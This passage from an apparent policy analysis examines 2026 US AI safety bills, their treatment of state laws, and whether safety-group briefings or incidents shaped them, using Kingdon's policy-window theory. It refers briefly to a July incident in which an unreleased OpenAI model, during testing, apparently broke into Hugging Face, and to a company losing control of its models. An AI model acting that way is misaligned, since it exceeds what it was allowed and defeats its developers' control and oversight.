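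The proposals' treatment of state laws is more revealing, because Trahan changed her position. Her June draft with Obernolte and the FRONTIER Act they introduced in July would both have overridden many state laws. Safety and child-protection groups objected to the override, and the coalition's letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published, asked for "a strong floor". On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that let states keep stronger rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The same day, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quoted Jacobs describing the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

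The phrase may not be borrowed, since American lawmakers have long used it about federal standards of every kind. The election is a simpler explanation for Trahan's change of position. According to Bullock, she had accepted the override as part of a compromise with Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Once the Democrats had won the House, she needed a Republican partner less. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though the two were still talking. The groups' objections may have mattered, but she had resisted them until the election strengthened her bargaining position.

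Anthropic's access didn't determine the text of the bills either. In October the company circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would have let auditors certify themselves and required the government to go to court before blocking a model. None of the three December proposals adopts these provisions or the draft's position on overriding state laws. Companies will have more chances to weaken the bills in committee, where much of the bargaining takes place.

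Members of Congress still did not clearly agree on what a final law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats will have 56 senators in January and at least 259 members of the House. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. If President Trump vetoes a bill, they will need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House to override the veto.

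### Policy windows

The best-known account of why governments suddenly take up an issue is political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews about American health and transport policy. Kingdon described three mostly separate "streams": problems that worry officials, proposals that specialists develop and argue over, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a crisis makes a problem urgent or an election changes who is in charge. People who have spent years on a proposal then try to present it as a solution to the problem before attention moves on.

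Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. Before a window opens, they repeat an idea to officials and colleagues until it no longer sounds strange, which he called "softening up". ControlAI's briefings are an example. Few of the politicians it met had thought much about superintelligence, and ControlAI gave them an account of the danger that they might remember when something went wrong.

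The events of 2026 fit this theory but don't show whether the briefings mattered. Some people think Congress was responding to the incidents and insiders' warnings, and would have reacted in much the same way if no safety group had ever visited it. Others think years of briefings had prepared legislators to understand what was happening.

If the incidents led to the bills, many sponsors would probably never have dealt with safety groups, the provisions would fit what had just happened, and similar bills would appear in places without a campaign. Signs that the briefings led to the bills would include drafts older than the incidents, sponsors who had known the groups for some time, and stronger reactions from offices that had received briefings than from similar offices that hadn't.

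### What was ready before the summer

The dates suggest that much of the bills' text was already written when OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to test frontier models before release that same day (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two days later, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which came from a 269-page draft they had published on 4 June (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

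The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Like Sobel's amendment, the bill seems to have come from an earlier and more general worry about losing control of AI, although it looks like a response to the break-in. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that it covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the break-in involved an unreleased model and began during a test. Legislators writing a bill from scratch in response to the break-in would presumably have made sure it covered such an incident.

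But legislators can be ready to act without safety groups having prepared them. Obernolte has an advanced degree in AI and calls it his "first calling", according to L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). He had pushed for a federal framework for years and hardly needed a campaigner to explain the technology. Trahan wrote that an earlier event, Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model with its new hacking abilities, had motivated her to support the June draft.

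Schiff (2026) offers better support for the view that preparation mattered. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he said he had spent four years learning about AI from "experts, companies and researchers" and had heard about the threat to humanity for years. He didn't name any safety group, and as a senator from California he hears from people at AI companies too. He also has a reason to say he was paying attention, because critics accuse Congress of neglecting the issue.

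There are a few signs that safety groups have been directly involved. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, advised on a bill by the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis to protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they published more about their models. That June, long before the incidents, the Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi said at a hearing that nobody should release advanced AI "until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Beyer said in November 2026 that he and his co-sponsors were still asking "experts and safety leaders" to comment on their text.

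Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, may have had more influence on the wording. That unusual term appears in California's SB 813 and the June federal draft, and the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts also rely on such bodies. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman praised the FRONTIER Act when it came out, according to Capitol Releases. His praise doesn't prove that Fathom supplied the idea to Trahan and Obernolte, but a researcher could check whether it did by comparing Fathom's earlier papers with successive drafts.

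### What the incidents added

The argument that the incidents influenced legislators rests on how much stronger the proposals became. Before the summer, the leading federal draft would have replaced state safety laws with rules on transparency and auditing. Afterwards, sponsors proposed licences, government testers inside companies and limits on the pace of progress. Jacobs and Beyer both cited the incidents as a reason for their bill, and Beyer also cited the "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Politicians don't always give their real reasons, but nothing else in those months showed so clearly that a company could lose control of its own models.

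The evidence that insiders' warnings change laws is weaker. According to LaCasse, unnamed sources told Semafor that Jacob Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bill by senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. But Klobuchar and Thune were already working on a bill in July. In the week before Coxon resigned, Lieu and his colleague Bill Foster also met the House Democratic leader to discuss a special AI committee, the Hindustan Times reported. Coxon's resignation may have brought Cruz in or sped up the talks. The sources expected the bill within about a week, but it was not among the three main proposals in December.

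Voters may have influenced legislation as much as either the incidents or the briefings did. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That could explain why members proposed stronger bills after the election, but not the drafts from June and July. Worry about electricity bills also doesn't lead naturally to limits on self-improving AI, so someone had to suggest that idea.

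Lieu's record shows how the explanations can combine. According to lgonza, when ControlAI began its campaign, Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Yet in 2024 he was asking what harm a law would prevent. Two years later, an incident in July gave him an example, and by late November he was trying to get his kill switch bill passed before the old Congress ended. Early warnings had got his attention but had not led to a bill. But many other members saw the same incident, and he was one of the few who had a bill to introduce that week.

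One case can't show how common this is. Suppose a safety group had briefed 100 offices before the summer, and a researcher compared them with 100 similar offices that the group hadn't briefed. After the incidents, the number supporting a strong safety bill rose from four to 24 among the briefed offices and from two to ten among the others. The briefings would account for 12 of the 20 new supporters in the briefed group, since the other group gained eight without them. If support had risen by eight in both groups, the briefings wouldn't have made the offices any readier to act.

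ControlAI could help someone carry out this study. Offices that agree to a briefing are probably more interested than the rest to begin with, so a fair study would compare briefed offices with those that had agreed to a briefing but hadn't yet had it when OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. There may be only a handful of the latter.
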